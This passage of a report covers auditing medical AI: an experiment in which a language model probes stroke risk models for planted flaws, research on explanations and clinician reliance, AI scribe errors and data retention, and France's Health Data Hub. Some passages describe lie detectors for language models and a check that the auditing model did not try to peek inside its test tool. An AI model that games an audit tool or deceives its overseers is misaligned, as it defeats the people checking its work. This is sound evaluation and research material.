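| A reversed risk factor | Drowsiness lowers the predicted risk of death instead of raising it | 22% | 21 of 24 |
| An implausible step | The predicted risk of death jumps when systolic blood pressure exceeds 159 | 54% | 24 of 24 |

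The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could write code that sent any number of invented patients to the clinical model and returned their log-odds. It had no access to the clinical model's parameters, the training data or any patient's outcome. Astra received an explanation of the inputs and instructions to describe the clinical model and list its problems and any relationships that a doctor would not expect. The prompt did not mention planted flaws.

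Astra audited each of the 32 models three times in separate sessions. A typical session took 16 minutes and 12 rounds of code. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging the answers before the first session, and a program applied them. While preparing, they noticed that the tool's error messages could reveal the layer of code that added the flaw, so they rewrote the tool. They later checked every call in these sessions and found none that tried to look inside the tool.

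### Finding them

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. All three failures were on one logistic regression model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder (difficulty judging where things are). This was the weakest of the eight effects they reversed. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the experiment amounts to 24 tests rather than 72, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%.

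Astra also wrote a surrogate for each model, with a mean R-squared of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a conventional surrogate that the researchers fitted. Astra's surrogates were least faithful for the neural networks, at 0.941. They were also long, with a median of 128 terms against 42 for the conventional one. A program can check a formula that long, but a doctor could not use it to understand a patient's score.

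Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program that audited the models through queries. It found all 24 flaws, and all 45 problems it reported passed their check. The comparison with Astra favours the program, because they knew which kinds of flaw to look for, gave it a list of established risk factors and had it measure problems the same way the check did. Astra had to devise its own search and supply the medical knowledge. Even so, the result suggests that a hospital with a specific worry, such as whether a score is too low for older women, may need only a short script.

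Astra's prompt listed the same three types of problem that the researchers had planted. The experiment therefore does not show how Astra would handle a type its prompt did not list, and finding such problems is the main reason to prefer a general auditor to a script.

### Hundreds of doubtful reports

Astra reported 1,132 problems in the 96 runs, of which the program could check 1,089. Of these, 655 (60%) failed. Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10% to fail. To pass, a reported group or step generally had to change the model's log-odds by at least 0.25, enough to raise a risk of 20% to 24%. After seeing the results, Liu and Yang sorted the failures by cause.

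| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present in the model, but smaller than the threshold | 412 | 38% |
| True for some patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Nearly all the small effects reported were steps in the tree-based models and explainable boosting machines, whose predictions change only in steps. The median size was 0.15, enough to raise a risk of 20% to about 22.5%. Astra mostly described real features of the models, but few doctors would want to know about them.

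When a model had a planted flaw, the long list mattered less, because Astra put that flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. The results for the clean models are more worrying. Astra listed an average of 17 problems for each of them, against 10 for the flawed ones, and reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs. The first problem on the list passed the check in only six of those runs, and in 11 the model did not have that problem. A hospital does not know in advance whether its model has a serious flaw, and it could not find out from the first problem Astra lists.

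The hospital could check the reports with more queries, though, since each one is a claim about what the model does. Liu and Yang suggest having the language model propose problems and a program check them before anyone reads them. This would remove most of the false reports without any patient data.

Testing a claim about patients requires patient data. Astra listed 601 relationships in the clean models that were not established risk factors, and Liu and Yang tested them on the patients who had joined the trial later. Only 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs, so most were noise that the models had learned. When Liu and Yang first discarded the relationships that were not clear in the training data, 33% of the rest held up, about the same as the 30% from a standard statistical search.

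### How much carries over to a hospital

The stroke models had 25 inputs, which make only 300 pairs and 2,300 groups of three, so a program could try them all. Even the flaw that affected the fewest patients, a reversed effect of unconsciousness in about 1% of them, was easy to trigger because Astra could switch that input on and off. An X-ray image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 50,000 inputs and over a billion pairs, and an auditor would learn almost nothing from changing two pixels. The result is therefore good evidence about risk scores but weak evidence about models that read images.

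Astra also had better access than many customers do. It could query the model without limit and received an exact score each time. An auditor of a score built into an EHR may have only stored scores to work from. If the hospital has seen few elderly women with a particular symptom, the auditor can learn little about how the model treats them. Some products return only an alert, which conveys much less than a score.

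Astra examined the model only through queries, but it relied on documentation. Its prompt gave the type of model, the patients it was trained on, the training period, and the name and coding of all 25 inputs. A hospital needs the same list of inputs to make up a test patient, and even the repealed US disclosure rule did not require vendors to name every input.

The planted flaws were also large, and most would look odd to any doctor. An audit like this cannot detect a model whose relationships are all sensible but whose predictions are wrong for a particular hospital. Detecting such a model requires data on patients' outcomes, as in Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis score. Liu and Yang also tested only one language model on one public dataset, whose published results Astra may have known.

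### When queries are not enough

In a separate experiment, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) compared audits of neural networks with and without access to their parameters. Liu and Yang trained small networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. In one network's training data, they recorded too few deaths among women farmers over 65, to imitate deaths that go unrecorded because families take the patient home to die. The network learned to underestimate these women's risk. Auditing this network, Astra found the group in all six runs in which it could run code, three with the parameters and three without. Access to the parameters also made no measurable difference in describing larger networks, which had up to 38,401 parameters.

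In the stroke study, Liu and Yang also gave Astra the parameters of the two clean neural networks. Its surrogates had an R-squared of 0.951 with the parameters and 0.947 without them.

This is the best evidence so far that a vendor can allow a useful audit of a clinical score without revealing its parameters. It does not refute Casper and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. They noted that queries can show that a failure exists, but no finite number can rule one out without further assumptions. Liu and Yang could count the flaws Astra missed because they had planted them, but a hospital that finds nothing can't know whether the model is sound or the search missed a flaw.

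Casper and colleagues also note that a product often has several parts. A filter may block some inputs or change some outputs, and an auditor who sees only the final output cannot test the filter and the model separately. Black-box audits also give little guidance on how to fix a problem. In Liu and Yang's simulation, repairing the biased network required editing its parameters, which was Astra's weakest task. Its best attempts at a precise repair corrected most of the error for the women farmers but also shifted other patients' scores, and a simple script did slightly better.

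The most serious gap is that a vendor's system might not return the real model's predictions, whereas Astra's tool always did. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment on swapped answers, seeing the raw score raised the auditor's AUROC by 0.08 above chance on average, and seeing the network's last internal layer added another 0.06. A dishonest vendor may find invented patients especially easy to spot, because some of them look unlike anyone a hospital would admit.

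In another task, Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to detect lies by four open-weight language models. An auditor with 3,000 replies and no internal access had an average AUROC of 0.90. With only 100 replies and access to one internal layer, it reached 0.92, and with all 3,000 replies and the layer it reached 0.98. Access to a single layer therefore helped more than 2,900 extra replies. But the detectors worked poorly on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, with an average AUROC of 0.67 even with full access, and for some kinds extra access made them worse. None of the lies was about medicine, so the results only suggest that access requirements suited to a risk score may not suit a product built on a language model.

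One way Casper and colleagues propose to protect trade secrets during an audit is to have auditors write their tests on a mock version of the model and its data, which the vendor then runs on the real version. For audits at the vendor's premises, Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites.

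### Explanation, interpretability and accuracy

A hospital could avoid misleading explanations by insisting on models that need none. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes perpetuates bad practice and that developers should build interpretable models instead. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her later proposal that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. The paper predicts that this rule would nearly eliminate black boxes from such decisions.

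The stroke models fit her argument well. The logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.794 for both outcomes, while the neural network had 0.791 and 0.789. A hospital that chose the neural network would have gained no accuracy and had a model that was harder to check. Her rule is harder to apply to images, where the input is thousands of pixels rather than 25 facts. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, a 2021 article in Science, says that many of the AI devices cleared in the United States use black-box models, perhaps because developers think these models perform better on images. The article warns against requiring explanations for these devices, because at present the explanations would have to be post hoc.

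In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reach a similar conclusion, doubting that current methods can earn doctors' trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias for individual patients. According to Cinà and colleagues, the three do see a use for explanations of a model's overall behaviour. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an article about a talk by Ghassemi, also recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems. Astra's 128-term surrogates are explanations of this kind.

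Some ethicists argue that accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and still do not know why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that it did not. On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to understand puts patients at risk for little benefit.

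The best-known counterexample is a neural network for predicting pneumonia deaths that rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. In past records they did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the asthma effect and correct it. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the mistake, because those records contained the same pattern. An audit through queries could have, since the mistake is the same sort of error as Liu and Yang's reversed risk factors.

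Cinà and colleagues therefore want both testing and explanation. They call for thorough testing of every model, and argue that explanations can help developers discard an implausible one before paying for a trial. They also find the comparison with drugs misleading, because an AI tool is more like an X-ray machine, whose operators have to understand enough to recognise when it fails. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's real calculation. They say it can give doctors a working sense of how the model behaves, help them justify their decisions, and make doctor and model more accurate together, which trials can test.

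### Whether explanations help clinicians catch a wrong AI

A randomised trial at the University of Michigan asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Unaided, they were right 73% of the time. They then saw predictions from an ordinary AI model and from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations based on the X-ray image.

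| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a gain that could have been due to chance. Sarah Jabbour, who led the trial, says in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. The trial used written cases, so clinicians might have done better with a patient in front of them, or worse if they were rushed.

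Other studies have had mixed results. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, found 13 studies that measured whether explanations improved performance. Explanations helped in five, made no difference in six and did harm in two. In some studies, explanations had the desirable effect of making clinicians trust the AI less when its advice was wrong.

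*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of its studies (16%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The prediction clearly improved accuracy, but the further gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

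The kind of explanation and the reader's experience may account for some of the disagreement. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a trial in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features in the image than with ones that compared it to typical examples. They also became more willing to accept the AI's advice, which helps only when the advice is right. In another trial the paper describes, less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, and experts did not benefit significantly.

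Language models often support an answer with a citation, which looks easier to check than a heat map. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with a language model. When physicians had first answered wrongly and the model was right, they switched to the correct answer 34% of the time if the advice had no supporting citation and 77% if it had one. But when physicians had been right and the model was wrong, 92% kept their own answer without a citation and only 35% with one. Some of this gap may come from differences between the questions, because the figures compare answers with a supporting citation to answers without one. The gap is still large, and it suggests that a citation mostly makes physicians more willing to follow the model, whether or not the model is right.

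*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) concludes from such evidence that developers should concentrate on verifying outputs instead of explaining them. One way is to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. Inaccurate predictions made their decisions worse, and withholding those predictions reduced the harm. But when the AI gave no prediction, clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed it, perhaps because they took the missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. Clinicians who had used AI before were no more likely than others to make this mistake.

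## AI note-writing tools: deleted recordings and data passed between companies

Doctors should find it easier to check an AI-written consultation note than a risk score, because they heard the conversation. Anyone checking the note later needs a recording or transcript, but vendors and hospitals usually delete both within weeks.

Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. Doctor and patient decided to stop the drug, but the AI tool wrote "Continue tacrolimus". A doctor who notices the mistake can fix it in seconds, but if the doctor misses it, the note appears to record an ordinary decision, and a pharmacist or an auditor has no reason to doubt it.

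### From the microphone to the record

Vendors call these tools AI scribes or ambient scribes. Most work in four steps:

1. A phone or computer in the consulting room picks up the conversation and sends the audio to the vendor.
2. A speech recognition model turns the audio into a transcript.
3. A language model turns the transcript into a draft note under the usual medical headings.
4. The doctor edits and approves the draft, which then goes into the EHR.

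At the second step, the speech model may mishear a drug's name or write words that nobody spoke. At the third, the language model may drop or distort something that the transcript has right. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient group's summary, describes an invented example of this that Goodman and Morgan gave in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A patient says that back pain feels "like fire across the side" and hurts to the touch but is no worse with movement. The draft note records musculoskeletal back pain and plans physiotherapy. The patient's own words might have made a doctor think of shingles, which can occur without a rash.

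Several companies may handle one conversation. *The AI purchase your practice cannot evaluate (and what to check)* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a typical chain in which the vendor collects the audio, a second company transcribes it, a language model in the cloud writes the note, and an analytics firm receives data about how the tool is running. *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) reports that some earlier tools also sent recordings to a third party for human review.

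Nabla, a scribe vendor with offices in France and the United States, publicly lists the companies that handle its customers' data. Google stores the data, in the United States for American customers and in Belgium for everyone else. Microsoft's Azure cloud handles "speech to text operations". A hospital can't tell from that entry whether Azure runs Nabla's own speech model or one of Microsoft's. A European hospital's data is also stored in Europe by an American company, the arrangement at issue in the French dispute over Microsoft's hosting of health data.

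American regulators do not check any of this before a hospital buys an AI scribe. Chauhan points out that vendors sell scribes as administrative tools, which fall outside the FDA's rules for medical devices, so no outside body has examined their performance.

### Invented text in Whisper transcripts

The best-known evidence about the second step concerns Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022 and that anyone can download. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's hosted version in April and May 2023 on 13,140 audio segments, averaging about ten seconds each, from interviews with 437 people. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

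The researchers ran every segment through Whisper twice. Correct transcriptions tended to stay the same, while invented text usually changed. When one speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", the first run added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. The researchers then hand-checked the segments where the two runs differed and Whisper had written more than the speaker said.

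The researchers found invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true figure may be higher, because the method missed any invention that was the same in both transcriptions. They judged 38% of the inventions harmful. In one, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. Others included made-up names, relationships and illnesses.

Whisper invented text more often for speakers with aphasia (1.7% of segments) than for the comparison group (1.2%), probably because speakers with aphasia pause more. About 41% of their audio contained no speech, against 15% for the comparison group. Koenecke and colleagues expect similar problems for very old people and people speaking a second language, two groups that doctors see often.

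A rate of 1.4% per segment adds up over a long recording. A 15-minute consultation contains about 90 ten-second segments. If each had an independent 1.4% chance of containing invented text, about 72% of consultations would contain some. This estimate is rough, because the interviews were not medical and a vendor may divide the audio differently.

Whisper also improved. When the researchers reran the 187 problem segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. They found one new case in a random sample of 250 segments. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced no comparable invented text on the 187 segments. That comparison slightly favors the other services, because the researchers had chosen segments on which Whisper failed.

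*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, still wrote text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) adds that developers have trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts, so the fault can spread to those models. A hospital checking for this fault would therefore need to ask a vendor what its own model was trained on, as well as whether it uses Whisper.

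### The dispute over Nabla

In October 2024, the Associated Press article *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) linked the study to hospitals. It reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using Nabla's tool, which was based on Whisper. OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in high-risk domains. The article and the study were not independent, because Schellmann co-wrote both and the Pulitzer Center helped fund both.

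Nabla's chief technology officer told reporters that the tool erased the original audio for "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected: "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

Nabla (2024) replied two days later in *How Nabla uses Whisper*. The company said it had spent three years and $5 million training its own model, based on Whisper, on 7,000 hours of hand-annotated medical conversations. Its software also splits each draft note into single facts, uses a language model to check whether the transcript and the patient's background information support each one, and drops any fact without definite support. The company had processed nine million consultations in two years, and said that users had never reported invented text as a significant problem.

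The fact check helps catch errors made in the third step but cannot catch those made in the second. If the speech model writes that the patient takes a drug nobody mentioned, the false statement passes the check because it matches the transcript. The lack of complaints is also weak evidence, since doctors can only report the invented statements they notice. The doctor's memory is a better safeguard. Nabla says the doctor who saw the patient reviews the note soon afterwards, remembering the visit as well as if they were writing the note from scratch.

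In a second post that week, Nabla (2024) reported that its engine was "immune" to the specific faults found in the Whisper study. Koenecke and colleagues have published their transcripts and labels, so an outside researcher could repeat such a test if Nabla gave access to its engine, ideally with some recordings Nabla had not seen.

Nabla also had reasonable grounds for deleting the audio. It said that its clinicians had overwhelmingly advised against keeping recordings, and that keeping them all would cause more ethical and privacy problems than it solved. According to the Associated Press article, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, refused to sign a form that would have let her child's health network share audio of a visit with companies including Microsoft. Social workers have similar worries about Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system that uses a scribe called Abridge.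 One told The Markup that many of her patients with conditions such as HIV do not even want the diagnosis in their chart (*Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits*, 2026).

### What hospitals and vendors keep

An auditor can find different errors depending on what survives.

| What someone has kept | What an auditor can find |
|---|---|
| Recording, transcript, draft and final note | Errors in transcription, errors in summarising, and whether the doctor corrected them |
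| Transcript, draft and final note | Errors in summarising, but not words that the speech model invented |
| Draft and final note | Only what the doctor changed |
| Final note | Nothing about how the AI performed |

Most hospitals seem to fall into one of the last two rows. According to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*, only the draft and the doctor's edits stay in the electronic record. The retention periods for UCLA Health, a Los Angeles hospital system, and for Microsoft's scribe, Dragon Copilot, come from the same article, and Kaiser Permanente's comes from The Markup. The English entry comes from wording that NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* suggests doctors use with patients.

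| Organisation or product | How long the recording lasts |
|---|---|
| Nabla | Not stored by default |
| NHS England's suggested wording | Until the clinician has checked the note |
| UCLA Health | 14 days |
| Kaiser Permanente, using Abridge | Up to 14 days |
| Microsoft Dragon Copilot | Up to 90 days |

In *Privacy & Security*, its description of how data moves through the product, Nabla says that it processes audio in pieces and discards each one, so by default a full recording never exists. It keeps transcripts and notes for 14 days unless the customer chooses another period. A doctor can therefore compare the note with the transcript during that period, but can check either against the audio only if they chose to store it for that visit.

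If a recording is deleted after two weeks, the clinician has time to finish the note, but no one can check the note against the recording when an error comes to light at the next appointment three months later.

Privacy is one motive for deletion, but Goodman and Morgan argue that American hospitals delete transcripts mainly because a patient's lawyer could demand them in a malpractice case. They think most or all US institutions do this, though they rely on conversations with colleagues because hospitals have not published their policies. Vendors that keep de-identified transcripts and audio can use them to build new products, and they then have more evidence about the consultations than the hospitals that pay them.

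### How accurate the notes are

The largest recent test used actors' scripts instead of patients, so the deletion of recordings did not affect it. Ontario's government had approved 20 scribe vendors for the province's doctors. Staff from the provincial health agency and health ministry ran two simulated consultations through each vendor's tool, and the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed the results. Every tool made at least one kind of mistake. *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that nine invented information about the patient, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details.

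Two conversations are too few to rank the vendors, but they give a rough idea of how common inventions were. If all 20 tools were equally likely to invent something, nine of them doing so in a two-conversation test would mean about one conversation in four. *Beyond human ears*, a 2025 review, cites rates of only 1% to 3% from other studies. Researchers define inventions differently, according to the review, and the Ontario testers may also have written conversations that were harder than those in a typical visit.

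Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors arose in testing and not in appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. This is true, but the province approved the tools anyway, and once the recordings of appointments were deleted, nobody could easily check the notes for the same errors. A better defence is that the tools have changed. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, notes that the findings apply to versions in use through summer 2025, and recommends regular evaluation because the tools change.

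Smaller studies have reported more favourable results. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six tools for primary care and rated all of their notes good or excellent, although every tool left something out. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, each pair containing a clinician's note and an AI note from the same outpatient appointment. The AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes had their largest advantage in organisation (4.67 against 3.89 out of 5) and scored slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83).

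With 18 pairs, that difference in accuracy could easily be chance. But a well-organised note can get a high total score and still contain a false statement that could hurt the patient. The evidence on overall quality is also mixed, as Healthcare Dive reported in September 2026 on research that found AI notes significantly worse than human ones. Goodman and Morgan complained in late 2025 that peer-reviewed studies of real visits had not established how often AI scribes' notes contain made-up information or whether doctors notice it. Researchers need the recordings or transcripts to find out.

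### HIPAA and the business associate agreement

In the United States, hospitals control what vendors do with patient data mainly through contracts required by the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a privacy law. A hospital may give a vendor identifiable patient information without asking each patient if the vendor works on the hospital's behalf and signs one of these contracts, called a business associate agreement. The agreement limits how the vendor may use the data and requires it to protect the data and report breaches. The vendor must also hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions.

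Every vendor will say that it complies with HIPAA, so Chauhan advises buyers to get a list of every subcontractor and the data each one receives, and to check that the agreements bind every company in the chain. Ontario's experience supports this advice. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors had not supplied the outside security reports or certificates that the province required, and five had not supplied threat or privacy assessments, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, written by doctors in Healthy Debate, treats this reliance on vendors' own word as a bigger finding than the invented text.

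The contract needs a separate clause on data retention. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that a single visit can produce audio, a transcript, a summary, a draft note and system logs. It recommends that the agreement specify who owns the output and when the vendor must delete each item.

According to Foley & Lardner's guide *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care*, a vendor generally needs each patient's authorisation to train a model on identifiable records. The exception is training that counts as part of the hospital's own operations, which is hard to argue for a product the vendor sells to others. But HIPAA no longer applies to records that the vendor has properly de-identified, and an agreement can allow the vendor to do this. A hospital that objects to commercial use therefore has to forbid de-identification as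 well as training.

The law also makes it inconvenient for hospitals to keep recordings. Under HIPAA, patients have a right to see and amend the records that hospitals use to make decisions about them. Thompson Coburn's *Compliance considerations and practical guidance for deploying AI scribes in healthcare* advises hospitals to decide whether that right covers audio and draft transcripts. McDermott's *All about AI scribes* warns that retained recordings may count as part of the medical record, which state law can require a hospital to keep for years. A hospital avoids both problems by deleting recordings and drafts quickly.

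Even a thorough business associate agreement covers privacy, not accuracy. HIPAA does not give a hospital the right to test the vendor's model or to be told about new versions, so the hospital has to negotiate those terms.

### A hospital that blocked a tool

Relying on contracts fails if a doctor sends patient data to a company on their own initiative. *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (ICT&health, November 2026), which draws on reporting by the health news site STAT, described such a case at Monument Health, which operates in South Dakota and Wyoming. Monument Health found that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records into OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers medical questions from published research. It restricted access to the tool, and its chief information officer, Patrick Woodard, then faced objections.

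The legal position depends on whether Monument Health had an agreement with OpenEvidence or the physician had accepted one individually, which is unclear. OpenEvidence describes its tool as "HIPAA Compliant" on its homepage and offers an agreement that a single user can accept, so a doctor could easily conclude that entering patient details is allowed.

Before staff at MaineHealth, another health system, reach the OpenEvidence site, they see a notice titled *Do NOT enter PHI or other sensitive data into OpenEvidence*. PHI, or protected health information, is HIPAA's term for identifiable patient data. MaineHealth explains that agreements with individual users do not cover the sharing of its data. It had tried to negotiate its own agreement with OpenEvidence but had not reached acceptable terms.

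Other hospitals have brought the same tool under their control. The University of Texas Medical Branch put OpenEvidence inside its EHR in March 2026, and clinicians log in with their hospital accounts (UTMB, 2026). On 3 December, about a month after the Monument Health report, OpenEvidence offered to connect its tool to any American hospital's record system for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). The offer includes agreements with whole institutions (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration*).

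Monument Health's decision to block OpenEvidence was defensible, but some doctors who lose access at work will use the tool on their own phones, where the hospital can see even less. ICT&health cites a study that counted 952,008 American clinicians who had used OpenEvidence by June 2026. An institutional agreement is the better solution if the hospital can get acceptable terms, although it would not show whether the tool's answers are right. The study of clinicians' queries did not measure accuracy either.

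### Ways to keep some evidence

A hospital can check its AI scribe's notes without keeping recordings for years. It can choose some visits at random, with the patients' consent, and have a reviewer compare each note with its recording before the usual deletion date.

Suppose that 2% of notes contain a serious false statement. A reviewer who checks 150 random notes has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the reviewer checks 300 and finds no serious false statements, the hospital can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. Checking 300 notes at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours, and the hospital would have to repeat at least part of the work when the vendor changes its model.

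The hospital should choose which visits to store for an audit. Nabla lets clinicians agree to store the audio of a particular visit if their employer allows it and the patient consents. This rule is sensible for privacy but produces a poor sample, because a doctor may not think to save the rushed visit in which the tool was most likely to fail. Even a random sample will under-represent sensitive conversations, because patients are more likely to refuse consent for them.

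Goodman and Morgan suggest keeping transcripts in stages according to risk. Hospitals could permanently remove identifying details from some transcripts and keep others only for quality improvement, which may prevent a patient's lawyers from obtaining them. Goodman and Morgan also want new legal protection for identifiable transcripts that researchers could use widely. A hospital that removes identifying details should store the de-identified draft and final note with each transcript, because nobody could match them up later.

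Some evidence about the software can be kept after the visit. In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, Shah, a lawyer, recommends putting only what the clinician has reviewed in the medical record, keeping drafts for a set period, and storing system logs in a separate file. Chauhan wants vendors to be able to reconstruct the prompt, raw output and model version for a particular visit three years later. A court could then see what the software wrote and which version wrote it, but not what the patient said. The prompt and output contain patient information, so they would need the same protection as the medical record.

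The hospital could also keep the audio itself. The vendor would then no longer have better evidence than the hospital, but the hospital would take on the legal duties that make deleting recordings attractive. The vendor would still process each conversation unless the hospital ran both the speech model and the language model on its own computers. Magdeburg University Hospital in Germany runs a language model this way. A hospital could do the same with the speech model Whisper, whose parameters are public, but the hospital would then be responsible for finding any text that Whisper invents.

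## France's Health Data Hub and the dispute over Microsoft hosting

Nabla keeps its European customers' data on Google servers in Belgium. In 2019 France similarly chose Microsoft to host its national health research platform, the Health Data Hub. Lawsuits and parliamentary inquiries followed. After six years of promises to move the platform to another host, the move is still unfinished as of December 2026.

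### What the platform is for

A July 2019 law set up the Health Data Hub (Plateforme des données de santé), a public body meant to help researchers and companies use health data. Its 56 members include the state, health insurers, hospitals, research institutes and industry. The hub describes itself on its website as a "one-stop shop" for access to this data.

The Health Data Hub's most important source is the Système national des données de santé (SNDS), a national database built mainly from the claims that the public health insurer pays. The claims show what care a person received and when, but very little about the person's condition. For example, the SNDS doesn't record body mass index, smoking or drinking. A team that wants to train a model on scans or test results has to match the claims with another database, and the hub keeps copies of some of these other databases for that purpose.

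A project needs two approvals. A scientific and ethics committee checks that it serves the public interest, and the CNIL, France's data protection authority, checks that it respects privacy law. Staff then place the data in a secure workspace that belongs to the hub. Researchers can analyse patients' records there, but can take out only anonymised results. In its figures for 2025, the Plateforme des données de santé (2026) counts 140 projects involving hospitals and 57 involving companies, 33 of them start-ups.

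The founders intended the hub to hold its own copy of the main SNDS database. For years it had no copy, mainly because of the dispute over Microsoft, so the insurer's staff had to extract the data for each project.

### Why the hub chose Azure

The Health Data Hub (2024) says it chose Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in 2019 because Azure was mature, met the hub's technical needs and had the certification that French law requires of anyone hosting health data. It adds that the state could buy Azure immediately through an existing contract.

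The health ministry's statistics department, which ran the project at first, chose Azure mainly to get a working platform quickly, because the government had made health a priority for AI. It thought no French company offered an equivalent service, and a tender would have taken months. It treated Azure as a host for the prototype that the hub could leave once a French service was ready.

The department could have looked harder at CASD, a French secure computing centre for researchers. CASD had been running since 2010 and had handled sensitive data with the CNIL's permission since 2014. Its gaps were probably fixable. It lacked some things the hub wanted, including up-to-date graphics cards and the capacity to handle sudden peaks in demand, and it got its health hosting certificate only in December 2019, two months after the Microsoft contract.

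The lack of a tender also led the anti-corruption association Anticor to complain to the financial prosecutor in March 2021, alleging favouritism, according to a written question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

### The court, the CNIL and the first promise

In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, an agreement that many companies relied on to send personal data to the United States. A group of associations and trade unions then asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to suspend the hub's use of Microsoft. The CNIL told the court that the most effective solution would be a host not subject to American law.

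On 13 October 2020 the judge handling urgent cases refused the suspension. The judge reasoned that the European ruling concerned transfers to the United States and did not forbid an American company to process data inside the EU. The judge accepted that US authorities might still demand data from Microsoft, but gave more weight to the hub's usefulness during the Covid-19 epidemic and to the fact that the data did not contain names. The hub had to strengthen its protections under the CNIL's supervision.

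The court let the hub carry on but acknowledged the risk. The health minister, Olivier Véran, promised that the hub would leave Microsoft within 12 to 18 months, as an MP recalled at a 2021 hearing of the Assemblée nationale. The council of the public health insurer refused to hand over a copy of the SNDS, and the CNIL would not approve a permanent transfer of the full dataset, according to the payments news site PYMNTS, citing Reuters.

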